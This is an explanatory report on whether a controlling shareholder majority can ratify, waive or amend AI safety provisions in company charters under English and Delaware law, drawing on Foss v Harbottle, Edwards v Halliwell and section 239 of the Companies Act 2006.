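# Majority Ratification and Supermajority Protection of Safety Terms in AI Companies' Charters

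## How companies vote, and what a safety term is

A company's charter is its binding constitution. It is called the "articles of association" in England and the "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware. Most of a typical charter concerns shares, directors and meetings, but a few AI companies have added provisions meant to protect the public from dangerous AI. Any such provision is called a "safety term" in this report. OpenAI relies on a nonprofit with power over the company that builds its models, and Anthropic relies on a trust that elects most of its directors.

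Safety terms raise a problem much older than AI. The people who hold most of a company's votes may at some point prefer not to follow the company's own rules. They might forgive a breach afterwards, set the rule aside once, or delete it. English judges have dealt with disputes like this since at least *Foss v Harbottle* in 1843. *Majority rule* (Mendelsohn, 2010) explains that the case generally leaves it to the company, not a single aggrieved member, to sue over a wrong done to the company. But OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statute and judges determine what their shareholders may do. A Delaware judge may find the reasoning in English cases persuasive but is free to reject it.

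### Who decides what

Directors run the company as a board. Shareholders own it and vote at meetings. (English statutes call them members, and Delaware's calls them stockholders.) Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter may limit the directors' powers or give some of those powers to other people, as long as the provision does not conflict with state law. A charter can therefore give a safety committee a veto over the board.

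English law has a similar starting point. The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, a template that applies by default, let the directors exercise all the powers of the company. Shareholders need a 75% vote to instruct the directors to do something or refrain from it, and the instruction does not undo anything the directors have already done. Under the template, a person with 51% of the votes therefore cannot simply order the board to release or withdraw a model.

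A controlling majority, meaning a person or group able to win an ordinary vote alone, can usually choose the board. By default in Delaware, the candidates with the most votes win the seats, and the holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director at any time without giving a reason. But if the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause to remove them unless the charter has a different rule. And if the charter lets one class of shares elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Outside those cases, a controlling majority has less need to give the directors orders, because it can replace them.

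Shareholders also vote directly on a few large matters. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware corporate law, notes that some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval. Charter changes also need a shareholder vote, with minor exceptions.

### Counting the votes

An ordinary resolution is a members' decision passed by more than half of the votes cast, while a special resolution needs at least 75%. Both terms come from English law. The *Companies Act 2006* requires the notice of a meeting to include the text of any special resolution and state the intention to propose it as one. If the Act requires a resolution without specifying the kind, an ordinary one is enough unless the company's articles require a higher majority.

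How the company takes the vote can change the result. On a show of hands, each member present has one vote, however many shares they own. On a poll, each share normally carries one vote. When members vote in writing without a meeting, the required percentage is a share of all the votes that eligible members hold, so not responding has the same effect as voting against.

Delaware's default rule for ordinary business is similar, but it requires a majority of the shares present at the meeting, in person or by proxy, that can vote on the matter, rather than a majority of the votes cast. Suppose holders of 80 of a company's 100 votes attend. They cast 38 votes for a proposal and 30 against, and the holders of the other 12 abstain. The proposal would pass on a poll in England, with 38 of the 68 votes cast, but fail in Delaware, where it would need 41 of the 80 present.

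English and Delaware rules differ more when a company wants to change its charter. An English company amends its articles by special resolution under the *Companies Act 2006*, so a holder of 51% cannot do it alone. In Delaware, the board must first adopt a resolution that proposes the change and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of all the outstanding stock entitled to vote must then approve it, regardless of how many vote. If there are 100 votes in total, 51 must be in favour. A controlling majority with a willing board can therefore rewrite most of a Delaware charter, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

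A charter can include a supermajority provision, which requires more than a simple majority for a given act. Delaware permits such a provision for any corporate action, whether the voters are shareholders, a class of shareholders or directors. If a charter requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that same larger vote can alter or repeal the requirement. Otherwise, a simple majority could repeal a 75% requirement and immediately take the action it restricted.

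English companies can likewise "entrench" an article, so that changing it takes more than a special resolution, although the members can still change it if they all agree. Parliament has passed a limit on how an existing company can entrench an article, but the law firm Myerson notes in *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association* that this limit is not yet in force, so a special resolution is enough to entrench one.

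A class vote depends on who votes as well as how many. A company can divide its shares into classes with different rights, and a class can consist of a single share. When a proposed amendment would harm the powers, preferences or special rights of one class, Delaware law gives that class a separate vote, even if its shares carry no vote on anything else. If the class votes no, the amendment fails.

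A class vote protects only the rights that belong specifically to that class of shares. In 2022, Fox Corporation's board proposed to shield the company's officers from damages for carelessness, which would cost holders of its non-voting Class A shares a possible claim. The Delaware courts held that the change did not affect a power, preference or special right of the Class A shares, so their holders had no right to a class vote.

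### Where safety terms fit

One kind of safety term is a required consent, under which a named body must agree before the company takes some step, such as releasing a powerful model. Another is a protected right to appoint directors. Companies often attach this right to a special class of shares, so that the class vote and the rule on removing directors both help protect it. A third is a stated purpose, which sets out for directors what the company is for.

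Safety terms do not include policies that a board adopts on its own authority, since the board can change them the same way. They also do not include the OpenAI Charter, which despite its name is a statement of principles and not the company's certificate of incorporation.

Purposes carry most weight in a public benefit corporation, or PBC. Delaware defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that is meant to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its charter must name at least one specific benefit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. This duty requires directors to weigh safety against profit but does not guarantee that they will choose safety. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the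 duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Directors owe no duty to members of the public. In other respects a PBC follows the general corporation law, and the PBC rules require no special vote to change the stated benefit. Founders who want the benefit to be hard to change have to add a supermajority provision themselves.

### Five acts that "ratify" can blur

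A clause might require a committee's consent before the company releases a model. To *authorise* the release is to approve it beforehand, and if the right body does so in the right way, there is no breach. *Derivative Claims and Ratification*, Riley's article on English law, distinguishes authorisation from ratification by timing: shareholders who authorise a director's conduct prevent a breach, while shareholders who ratify it deal with one that has already happened.

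To *ratify*, then, is to approve an unauthorised act or a breach of duty after it has happened. Riley separates two senses within this narrower meaning. In the "internal" sense, the company frees a director from liability to it. In the "external" sense, the company validates a transaction with an outsider, such as a contract that the director had no authority to sign. A company might want to do only one of these, for example to keep the contract but still pursue a claim against the director.

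English law has a procedure for the internal kind. Under section 239 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the members may pass a resolution ratifying a director's negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust, but the votes of that director, and of any member connected with the director, do not count in favour. The section preserves the older case law on acts that a company cannot ratify, and most of the argument is about that case law. In Delaware, disinterested stockholders can approve or ratify a transaction in which directors have a personal interest. If an informed and uncoerced majority of the votes they cast is in favour, the directors are protected from a suit based on that interest. A separate Delaware procedure lets companies cure acts that lacked proper authorisation.

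To *waive* a requirement is to decide not to insist on it in one case while keeping it in force for all others. A waiver can come before or after the act, so it is easy to mistake for authorisation or ratification, but what people waive is a requirement or a right, whereas what they ratify is an act. Mendelsohn describes a failed attempt at waiver in *Cook v Deeks*, decided in 1916. Four people were the directors and only shareholders of a company. Three of them diverted a company contract to themselves, then passed an ordinary resolution that purported to waive the company's interest in it. The court still allowed the fourth to bring a derivative claim, a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf for a wrong done to it.

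To *amend* a charter is to change its text, and the change applies only from then on. If shareholders delete the consent clause on Tuesday, the company needs no consent on Wednesday, but an act that lacked the required consent on Monday still lacks it.

Finally, a company may *release* its directors from personal liability, which means giving up its right to recover money from them. This leaves the consent clause unchanged, and releasing the model may still have been a breach. Shareholders need not make this decision. English law preserves the board's power to settle or release a claim on the company's behalf. Delaware lets a charter remove directors' liability for damages in advance, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefit, or conduct before the provision took effect.

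Release and ratification overlap in practice. According to Riley, the more common view in England is that ratification alone frees the director, but some writers think the release binds the company only if the director gives it something in return.

### A company with 100 votes

Suppose an AI company has one class of shares, which carries 100 votes in total. One holder has 51 votes, and several smaller investors have the other 49. The charter forbids the company from releasing any model above a set risk level without a safety committee's written consent. Under another clause, shareholders need at least 75 votes to change this rule.

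The board finishes a model that is above the risk level. It does not obtain the committee's consent, and it releases the model anyway. The holder of 51 then calls a shareholders' meeting. (In Delaware only the board, or someone whom the charter or bylaws authorise, can call a special meeting, so assume that the bylaws give this holder the power. In England, according to LegalVision, a legal services firm, shareholders with 5% can ask the directors to convene one.)

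The holder of 51 votes can pass any ordinary resolution, 51 to 49, even if every investor votes against it. But to change the consent rule, that holder needs 24 more votes, nearly half of the investors' 49, and investors who together hold 26 votes can block the change.

Whether the 51 votes can ratify the release might depend on whether the resolution is meant to excuse the directors, confirm contracts the company has signed with customers for the new model, or waive the need for the committee's consent for this release only. It might also matter whether the holder of the 51 votes put those directors on the board or pressed them to go ahead.

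If 51 votes can excuse one release without the committee's consent, it is unclear what stops them from excusing later ones, leaving a rule in the charter that nobody follows. Does the 75-vote requirement protect only the rule's wording, or also the company's compliance with it? Could the committee cure the breach by consenting late, and could the majority replace committee members to get that consent? If 51 votes cannot excuse the release, which of the other investors may sue, and what could a judge usefully order once the model is already out?

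## The view that a majority can ratify a breach

The holder of 51 votes in that example has a serious argument that a majority can excuse the board. A company makes its decisions by voting, so if the directors have wronged the company, the people with most of the votes can decide not to pursue them. English judges have accepted some version of this argument since *Foss v Harbottle*. In its strongest form, it means that a court will not hear an investor who objects.

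### The two rules in Foss v Harbottle

Richard Foss and Edward Turton were minority shareholders in a company developing Victoria Park, an estate in Manchester. They sued the directors on behalf of every member except the directors. According to Mendelsohn, they alleged that the directors had misapplied the company's property and entered into illegal transactions. In 1843 the Court of Chancery dismissed the action because nothing prevented the company itself from suing. The court found that Foss and Turton were the wrong people to bring the claim, without finding that the directors had behaved properly.

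Lawyers now take two rules from the case. One is that the company is the proper claimant when somebody wrongs it. The Court of Appeal explained in *Prudential Assurance Co. Ltd. v. Newman Industries Ltd. and Others (No. 2)* (1982) that if B injures C, A generally cannot sue B for C's losses, because the claim belongs to C. A shareholder whose investment shrinks because the directors wasted the company's money is in A's position, since the company is a separate legal person.

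The other rule is that a member cannot take an irregularity in the company's internal affairs to court if the members could cure it with a vote. Lord Justice Jenkins gave the standard statement of both rules in *Edwards and Another v. Halliwell and Others* (1950), a Court of Appeal case about a trade union that raised its dues without the ballot its rules required. He reasoned that where a simple majority could make an act binding, most members must either favour the act or oppose it. If they favour it, there is nothing left to argue about (*cadit quaestio*). If they oppose it, the company can sue in its own name, so a lone member does not need to.

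The proper-claimant rule limits only who may sue, while the rule on curable irregularities can end the complaint altogether, even if nobody has voted. Payne (1999), in *A Re-examination of Ratification*, notes that the courts have generally asked whether the members could ratify an act, not whether they have done so.

### Why judges defer to the majority

The best-known reason is that a lawsuit would be futile. It comes from the Court of Appeal's 1875 decision in *MacDougall v. Gardiner*. The chairman of a shareholders' meeting had refused to hold a poll on a motion to adjourn, and a shareholder complained. The court would not intervene, since a majority was entitled to decide whether to adjourn. Lord Justice Mellish said that if the majority can properly do the thing complained of, "there can be no use in having a litigation about it", because the members would only have to meet again and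 the majority would get what it wanted. He added that the people at these meetings are not all lawyers and are likely to get some of the procedure wrong.

The reasoning is better than its application to those facts. A show of hands counts people, not shares, so the chairman's refusal of a poll may have hidden what the holders of most of the shares wanted. Chumir (1965), in *Challenging Directors and the Rule in Foss v. Harbottle*, calls the decision unsatisfactory because the common law gave members a right to demand a poll. Chumir also finds two readings of Mellish's words in later cases. On the broad reading, no irregularity can invalidate a resolution that needs only a simple majority. On the narrow reading, the irregularity must be minor enough for the majority to waive. The broad reading would allow a chairman to break almost any rule of procedure on ordinary business, and Chumir finds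 relatively few cases that support it.

A second reason is that whether to sue is a business decision. Chumir gives the example of a negligent director, whom a company may do better in the long run not to sue. Payne adds that a claim can damage the company's reputation or cost more than it recovers. Judges have long been reluctant to make such choices for a business. Lord Eldon remarked in *Carlen v Drury*, three decades before *Foss*, that the court did not have to take over managing every playhouse and brewhouse in the kingdom.

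*Prudential* shows what can happen when a minority shareholder does get into court. Prudential Assurance, which held 3.2% of the ordinary shares in Newman Industries, sued two of Newman's directors over Newman's purchase of assets from another company where they were also directors. The trial judge found that the two had conspired against Newman and made it overpay by £445,000. The Court of Appeal then heard about 40 days of argument, overturned most of those findings and put the damage at £45,000. It said that a shareholder in this position should first have to show a plausible case that the company has a claim and that an exception to *Foss* applies.

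Majority rule also stops one shareholder from blocking ratification. Payne traces ratification to the law of trusts, where each beneficiary can forgive a trustee only on his or her own behalf, so a trustee needs every beneficiary's agreement to be safe from suit. If companies worked this way, a person with a single share could refuse to forgive a director until paid to agree. A shareholder who was merely stubborn or unreachable could prolong a dispute for years.

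The shareholders also knew the terms when they invested, and they could have insisted on a supermajority provision. Mendelsohn cites Lord Wilberforce's remark, in a 1978 case, that people who take interests in companies limited by shares have to accept majority rule. A defender of majority rule can fairly argue that if the founders left a decision to a simple majority, a judge should not require a larger one.

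### What majorities have been able to approve

The most far-reaching example is *The North-West Transportation Company and James Hughes Beatty v Henry Beatty*, a Canadian appeal that the Privy Council decided in 1887. The company wanted to buy a ship from one of its directors. The directors put the purchase to the shareholders, and a majority approved it, but only because the seller voted his own shares in favour. The minority asked the court to set the purchase aside.

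The Privy Council upheld it, saying that a shareholder has "a perfect right to vote" on such a question even when his personal interest differs from the company's. A director has to act for the company when sitting on the board but may act selfishly when voting as a shareholder, because the vote is the shareholder's own property. Sir George Jessel had reasoned the same way ten years earlier in *Pender v. Lushington*, saying that people may exercise their property rights whatever their motives. The court in *Northern Counties Securities, Ltd v Jackson & Steeple, Ltd* (1974) repeated that a shareholder who votes at a general meeting owes the company no fiduciary duty, meaning no duty of loyalty.

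Payne thinks something went wrong when ratification moved from trust law to company law. A beneficiary who selfishly forgives a trustee gives up only their own claim, but a selfish majority of shareholders gives up the company's claim and so binds the minority. It can do this even though the directors owe their duties to the company, not to the shareholders who vote. The majority can also include the directors who did wrong.

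Two takeover cases are closer to the problem of a safety term, because in both the directors misused a power without obviously taking anything for themselves. In *Hogg v Cramphorn Ltd* (1966), an outsider named Baxter offered to buy all of Cramphorn's shares. The directors believed in good faith that a takeover would be bad for the company. They and their supporters had about 37,000 of its 126,181 votes, too few to be sure of stopping him.

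They therefore set up a trust for the employees, issued it 5,707 new shares with ten votes each, and lent it the company's money to pay for them. The new shares would have brought the directors' side to just over 51% of the votes. Samuel Hogg sued, having become the registered holder of 50 shares three weeks after the directors created the trust. The judge held that directors may not issue shares in order to keep control, even if they honestly believe the company will benefit. He also held that the share issue and the loans were invalid "unless ratified by the company in general meeting", so the shareholders could choose to keep a scheme meant to take a decision away from them.

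The judge also held that the directors had no power to attach ten votes to each share, because the company's articles gave every share one vote.

The directors of Bamfords Ltd issued shares during a takeover bid, and a general meeting later approved the issue by a simple majority. In *Bamford v Bamford*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 1969, minority shareholders argued that the meeting had no power to do so. Both sides agreed to assume for the hearing that the directors had acted from an improper motive, so no court found that they had.

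*Ratification by the General Meeting* (1970), a note on the case, explains that the judges at both levels upheld the vote for different reasons. Mr Justice Plowman, at first instance, thought the directors' improper motive had deprived them of the power to issue the shares, so the power passed to the general meeting. The appeal judges thought the directors had kept the power but misused it. The share issue was therefore voidable, which means that it stood unless the company chose to undo it, and the members could choose not to. According to a summary by Tax Management India, a legal information service, the appeal court also rejected an argument that the members needed a special resolution, on the ground that issuing shares was within the company's powers.

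*Bamford* is the best single authority for the holder of 51 votes, though it leaves some room for argument. According to the 1970 note, the judges decided that the general meeting was the right body to ratify the share issue, but did not separately consider whether a simple majority of that body can forgive a breach of duty. Neither *Bamford* nor *Hogg* involved directors who had skipped a step required by the articles.

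### What a majority cannot forgive

Even under the strongest version of majority rule, shareholders cannot approve something that the law forbids the company to do. Payne's example is a company that helps someone buy its shares in breach of the Companies Act. In the older cases, shareholders also could not approve an act beyond the company's powers. Jenkins recognised another limit, that a simple majority cannot approve an act for which the charter requires a special resolution.

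The most disputed limit is "fraud on the minority", which applies when the people who control a company defraud it. The Court of Appeal explained in *Prudential* that without this exception the minority's complaint "could never reach the court", because the wrongdoers would not let the company sue them.

The classic example is *Cook v Deeks*, in which three of a company's four owners took its contract for themselves and then voted to waive the company's interest in it. Payne classes the case with those in which directors give themselves the company's property, and a majority cannot ratify such a gift to itself. Under *Beatty* alone, the vote would have stood, because each of the three was voting shares that he owned.

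It is hard to say what counts as such a gift. In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver*, directors profited from shares that they could buy only because of their position. The court made them hand over the profit, but Lord Russell said that they could have protected themselves with a shareholders' resolution, before or after the event. The directors seem to have held most of the shares, so they could have passed the resolution themselves. The directors in *Cook* could not ratify their own breach in this way. The usual explanation is that the contract in *Cook* already belonged in fairness to the company. Payne is unconvinced, citing the amount of academic writing that has tried to reconcile the two cases and the uncertainty over what counts as corporate property.

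Payne thinks the underlying difficulty is that English judges looked at what the directors had done and ignored how the shareholders had voted. Mr Justice Vinelott, the trial judge in *Prudential*, tried to reverse this. He thought that a majority could ratify almost any lawful act within the company's powers, provided that its own interests did not conflict with the company's. Under his approach, a court would disregard the votes of anyone with a conflict. Academics attacked the idea as contrary to the earlier cases, and the Court of Appeal did not need to rule on it. Parliament later adopted a similar rule for directors' votes.

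### How section 239 counts the votes

Section 239 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which sets the procedure for ratifying a director's breach, covers failures to act as well as actions, so it applies to a board that never ran a required safety test. It also covers former directors, who cannot escape the voting rules by resigning first, and "shadow directors", people who are not on the board but whose instructions the board usually follows.

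The members must decide, normally by ordinary resolution, so the board cannot ratify its own conduct under this section. The company must work out which members are "connected" with the director, because it disregards their votes as well as the director's. *Correcting Directors Errors* (2020), by the law firm Ashfords, lists close relations, connected companies and firms, trustees and business partners. Elsewhere in the Act, a person who is also a director of the company does not count as connected, but section 239 removes that exception, so if a married couple both sit on the board, neither can vote to ratify the other's conduct.

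At a meeting, the company ignores any votes for ratification cast by the director or connected members, but counts any votes they cast against it. They may still attend, speak and count towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present. When the members decide in writing, the director and connected members are not eligible to vote at all, so the company works out the majority from everybody else's votes.

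Suppose the holder of 51 votes in the earlier example is the company's founder and sits on its board. The founder joined in the decision to release the model and now wants the shareholders to ratify it. The founder's 51 votes in favour do not count, so the resolution needs 25 of the other 49 votes if all of them are cast, or 8 if only 15 are cast at a meeting. In a written vote it needs 25 however few people reply. A founder who can pass any other ordinary resolution alone therefore needs support from other shareholders, who may have far smaller stakes.

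This reverses the result in *Beatty* for a director who seeks forgiveness after a breach, but a determined founder has several ways round it:

- **Approval in advance.** The section deals with ratification, and its text has no voting rule for approval that comes before the act. A founder who asks the shareholders first may still be able to rely on *Beatty* and vote.
- **Friendly shareholders.** A colleague of twenty years is not a connected person merely for being a colleague. Nor is an employee who owns shares and hopes for promotion. Payne had warned that it would be hard to find voters who were really independent, partly because the English share register does not show who ultimately benefits from a holding.
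- **Mutual forgiveness.** The section excludes "the director" whose conduct is in question. It does not expressly deal with two unconnected directors who took part in the same breach and propose separate resolutions, each voting to forgive the other.
- **Unanimous consent.** The section leaves this untouched, so if every shareholder agrees, the founder's agreement counts along with the rest.

Section 239 also does little to restrict a controlling shareholder who is not on the board. An investment company with 51 votes might have chosen every director and welcomed the release. It can still cast all 51 votes in favour and pass the resolution alone, unless it is connected with one of the directors or instructs the board often enough to be a shadow director.

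The section does not change which wrongs a majority can ratify, so *Cook v Deeks* still applies. A resolution to excuse a director is now valid only if enough eligible voters support it and the wrong is of a kind that can be ratified.

### A lab that skipped a safety step

A hypothetical AI lab is an English company whose charter requires the board to obtain an outside evaluation before releasing any model above a set level of capability. The clause requires no special majority to release a model or to excuse the board. The directors are in a hurry, so they skip the evaluation and release the model. No statute requires the evaluation, and none of the directors makes a private profit.

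On the majority-rule view, this is a case for the shareholders to settle. The directors had the power to release models and used it improperly, much as the directors in *Bamford* did with their power to issue shares. They broke a duty to the company, so the shareholders can forgive them by ordinary resolution, not counting the votes that section 239 excludes. A small shareholder who sued would face Mellish's objection that the majority could approve the release next week anyway.

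The practical reasons for restraint apply fairly well here. Suing the directors might deprive the lab of its management and would not recall any copies of the model, which is already public. A late evaluation might find nothing wrong. The shareholders may also know better than a judge whether the board was reckless or made one bad decision under pressure. Ratification would not remove the clause from the charter, so the board would still have to obtain an evaluation for its next model.

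The view is weaker on the question of who bears the loss. When directors waste a company's money, shareholders lose in proportion to their holdings, so a majority that forgives the directors is mostly giving up its own money. A safety clause, however, protects people who may own no shares. If the release were very profitable for the lab and dangerous for everyone else, the shareholders would be forgiving a risk that mostly falls on others.

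English courts have faced a similar problem with creditors. Once a company is insolvent or close to it, the money at stake is effectively theirs, and Payne reports that judges have doubted whether shareholders can still ratify directors' wrongs. The public has no such protection, and in 1999 Payne could find only a suggestion, in a government consultation paper, that directors might take account of the wider community. To stop shareholders from excusing a dangerous release, a judge would have to extend the rule on creditors a long way, and nothing in *Hogg* or *Bamford* would support that.

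Ratification would be less secure if the board had misled the majority. In *Prudential*, Newman's shareholders approved the disputed purchase after receiving a circular that misdescribed an earlier payment. The Court of Appeal still found that the two directors had dishonestly concealed the truth and cost the company £45,000. Directors of an AI lab who hid alarming test results before asking the majority to forgive a breach could face the same argument.

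If the board was candid, though, and the release was lawful, the English cases give an objecting shareholder little basis for a challenge. The founders could have made a breach of the clause harder to excuse by requiring a larger majority to approve any release without an evaluation. They did not, and a court that follows *Foss* has no obvious reason to impose that requirement itself.

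## The view that a simple majority cannot do what needs a special majority

Suppose that English lab's charter had allowed a release without an outside evaluation only if 75% of the votes approved. The directors skip the evaluation anyway, and the holder of 51 votes offers to forgive them. An objecting shareholder can answer that *Foss* leaves disputes to the majority because the majority can settle them, and 51 votes cannot settle this one. Under what lawyers call the special-majority exception, a member may sue when a company does by simple majority what its constitution allows only by a larger one.

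### A union that skipped its ballot

The leading case is *Edwards v Halliwell*. Rule 19 of the National Union of Vehicle Builders required a two-thirds majority in a ballot to change members' regular contributions. In December 1943 a meeting of delegates raised the contributions, along with some of the benefits, without a ballot. When some members of the Cricklewood branch refused to pay the increase, the union took away, or threatened to take away, membership rights such as the right to stand for certain offices. Two members sued the union and its executive committee on behalf of the whole branch, and Mr Justice Vaisey declared the increase invalid.

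The committee took the case to the Court of Appeal, which ruled in 1950. The committee's lawyers argued that skipping the ballot was a "mere irregularity" in the union's internal affairs, which *Foss* did not allow an individual member to take to court. They also argued that the membership had plainly accepted the increase, because the vast majority had paid the new rate without complaint and the union had not used the ballot rule for many years.

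All three judges rejected this. Lord Justice Asquith thought it an abuse of language to call the breach a mere irregularity when the union had tried to extort money and had punished people for refusing. Lord Justice Jenkins held that the ballot was a matter of substance, because its purpose was to protect members from increases that too few of them supported. It made no difference that the sums were only pence per week. He also refused to treat quiet payment as equivalent to a two-thirds vote, because members who paid, even if they had bound themselves, could not bind those who objected.

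Jenkins gave two reasons why *Foss* did not stop the claim. The first was that each member had a personal right to pay no more than the rules validly required, and *Foss* covers only wrongs done to the organisation. The second, which he considered sufficient alone, was that the union had done something that needed a two-thirds vote without holding one. A shareholder in an AI company would probably need the second reason more than the first. Releasing a model takes no money from any particular shareholder, so it is harder to present a missing safety step as a breach of a personal right.

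### Why the exception fits with Foss

Jenkins took the exception from Mr Justice Romer's judgment in *Cotter v National Union of Seamen* (1929). Members of the union had challenged a resolution to lend money to a miners' non-political movement, and their dispute was before the Chancery Division by 1928 as *Cotter and Others v. National Union of Seamen*. Romer pointed out that if *Foss* had no such exception, directors could act without a special resolution that the articles required, and the company could then insist that nobody else was entitled to sue. In practice the company would have done by ordinary resolution what its articles reserved for a special one.

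This follows from the logic of *Foss*, which assumes that a simple majority can always either approve an act or have the company sue over it. Suppose an act needs 75 votes out of 100, and 60 are in favour. Those 60 votes can keep the company from suing but cannot approve the act. If *Foss* still applied, the act would remain unauthorised and no member could challenge it. Lord Justice Mellish's point about futile litigation fails too, since another meeting would not approve the act unless 15 more votes were cast in favour.

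Defenders of majority rule should find this view fairly easy to accept. If the terms on which people invested bind the minority, they also bind the majority, including any term that requires a 75% vote.

It is less clear which safety terms the exception covers. The vehicle builders' rule specified a majority, but a clause that simply forbids a release without a safety committee's consent does not, so the holder of 51 votes can argue that the exception does not apply to it. The best reply is that the clause is part of the articles, and an English company needs a special resolution to change its articles. *Competing Interests and Conflicting Principles* (1986), a paper on the power to alter articles, connects the exception with that requirement. If 51 votes could approve any release that the clause forbids, the clause would protect nobody from the holder of those votes, even though deleting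 it takes 75.

### A managing director's veto

The strongest support for that reply comes from *Quin & Axtens Ltd v Salmon* (House of Lords, 1909). The company's chairman, Axtens, and one of its managing directors, Joseph Salmon, together held most of the shares. Article 75 left the management of the business to the directors, but under article 80 they could not take certain decisions if either Axtens or Salmon dissented. Axtens and another director wanted to buy one property and let another, and Salmon objected. The shareholders then approved both transactions by a simple majority at a general meeting.

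The company's barrister argued that once Salmon had blocked the directors, the decision passed to the shareholders. Lord Loreburn disagreed, in a speech that legalguide.ie's *Overview of Shares* reproduces. He said the directors could still manage the business, "but not altogether in the way they desired." The barrister also argued that "regulations" in article 75 covered any instructions the shareholders chose to give. Loreburn doubted that the word meant anything other than the articles. In any case, he said, the shareholders' resolutions failed because they were inconsistent with the articles.

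Article 80 is the closest English analogy to a safety veto. It let one named person refuse, rather than setting a higher majority, and a simple majority could not override the refusal. If a lab's articles forbid a release without a committee's consent, the committee's refusal should likewise bind both the board and the shareholders until the company changes its articles.

The analogy is limited because Salmon was a director and large shareholder with his own money at stake, whereas the members of a safety committee may own no shares. The shareholders in his case were also trying to authorise deals he had blocked, not to forgive directors who had already gone ahead without him.

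A slightly earlier case, *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* (1906), concerns the size of the majority more directly. Quimbee's *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co. Ltd. v Cuninghame* reports that holders of 55% of the shares voted to sell the company's assets, but the directors thought the sale unwise. Under the articles, shareholders needed three-quarters of the votes to instruct the directors. The court refused to force the sale. Lord Collins said a majority could override the minority only through the "special machinery" of a special resolution.

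A veto may be less secure if nobody is left to exercise it. In *Barron v Potter* (1914), a company's articles gave the board the power to appoint extra directors, but its two directors had fallen out and one would not attend board meetings. The judge held that because the board could not function, the shareholders could make the appointments themselves.

A controlling majority might make the same argument about a safety committee whose members have all resigned. *Salmon* suggests that a committee that refuses consent is using its power, so its refusal does not pass the decision to anyone else. An empty committee is a harder case, but founders can avoid the argument by stating in the charter that the company may not release a model while the committee has no members.

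### Changing the rule before acting against it

Even if the holder of 51 votes finds allies and reaches 75, the new majority may have to amend the safety clause before the company acts against it. The authority for this is *Imperial Hydropathic Hotel Co, Blackpool v Hampson* (1882), in which shareholders tried to remove two directors before their terms ended.

The hotel company's articles contained no power to remove directors early, but they let shareholders repeal or alter any of the company's regulations with three-quarters of the votes at an extraordinary meeting. The company argued that this power supported a resolution removing the two directors. Sir George Jessel replied that the resolution had not changed the articles, which still fixed the directors' terms. The shareholders should first have adopted an article that allowed removal and then used it.

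Lord Justice Cotton called the company's argument "an entire fallacy". He said that a power to change a rule is not a power to do what the rule forbids in a particular case. He contrasted a general law, which applies to everyone who comes within it, with a *privilegium*, a measure aimed at an individual.

For a safety term, this means that shareholders with enough votes to delete the clause are still bound by it until they do. Suppose shareholders with 80% of the votes want to release a model that the committee has blocked. On the reasoning in *Hampson*, they cannot vote for the release and point out afterwards that they could have changed the articles. They first have to propose an amendment, give proper notice of it and pass it.

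That procedure has some practical value. In *Hampson*, a meeting to change the articles needed seven days' notice to every shareholder, while a shareholder could put other business on the agenda by leaving three days' notice at the company's office. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a company must also send its amended articles to the registrar within 15 days after the change takes effect. Shareholders who would allow one urgent release may be less willing to delete a safety clause permanently and put the result on a public register.

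### Sections 21 and 22

In *Edwards*, counsel discussed whether the union's delegates could have repealed the ballot rule by one ordinary resolution and then raised the contributions by another. Sir Raymond Evershed, the senior judge, was not satisfied that this would survive a challenge, and he advised the union to have two-thirds of its members confirm any such repeal. Section 21 of the Act settles the question for companies by requiring a special resolution to amend the articles.

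Section 21 stops a simple majority from using the same manoeuvre in an English company. It gives less protection where the articles require more than 75%. Suppose a lab's articles require 90% approval for a release without an evaluation, but do not protect that requirement from amendment. Shareholders with 75% of the votes could delete it, and an ordinary majority could then approve the release. A minority could rely on Evershed's doubts about two-step evasion, but the 75% would have a strong reply based on the statute.

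Founders can deal with this by entrenching the requirement under section 22. Changing it could then require a 90% vote. Myerson gives a third party's consent as another example of a condition. Founders should also entrench the clause that imposes the condition, because section 22 does not expressly entrench it. Otherwise shareholders might try to delete that clause and then the safety term.

Section 22(2) of the Companies Act 2006 would let a company entrench a provision only when it is formed or with the agreement of every member, but this subsection is not yet in force. Better Regulation's *Provisions of the Companies Act 2006 coming into force* reproduces the order that brought in the other three subsections on 1 October 2009. The official text still marked section 22 as partly in force in August 2025.

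The BVCA (2012), a trade body for private equity and venture capital, sent the government a submission that helps explain the delay. It attached comments from two law society committees, which noted that the government had consulted on section 22 and its overlap with the rules on class rights. The committees warned that subsection (2), as drafted, would cause uncertainty for a significant number of companies and might lead to expensive litigation. The omission of subsection (2) is useful to an existing AI company because a 75% majority can entrench a safety term without the unanimous agreement that the subsection would require, which a single reluctant shareholder could refuse.

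A company that entrenches a provision must tell the registrar. When it later amends its articles and files the change, it must certify that the amendment complied with the articles. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, this alerts anyone who searches the register that special rules apply. However, the registrar may accept the certificate as sufficient evidence, so an objecting shareholder cannot rely on the registrar to catch a false one.

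A company formed since October 2009 also cannot make a safety term permanent, because section 22(3) of the Companies Act 2006 always allows an amendment if all the members agree, or if a court with the power to alter the articles orders it. Companies formed under older law could put a provision in their memorandum, a separate founding document, and declare it unalterable. The *Companies Act 2006 (Commencement No. 8, Transitional Provisions and Savings) Order 2008* (2008) preserves provisions that were already unalterable.

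The members can therefore dispense with third-party consent if they are unanimous. The simplest remedy is to make the third party a member. If a safety trust holds even one share, the members cannot be unanimous without its agreement.

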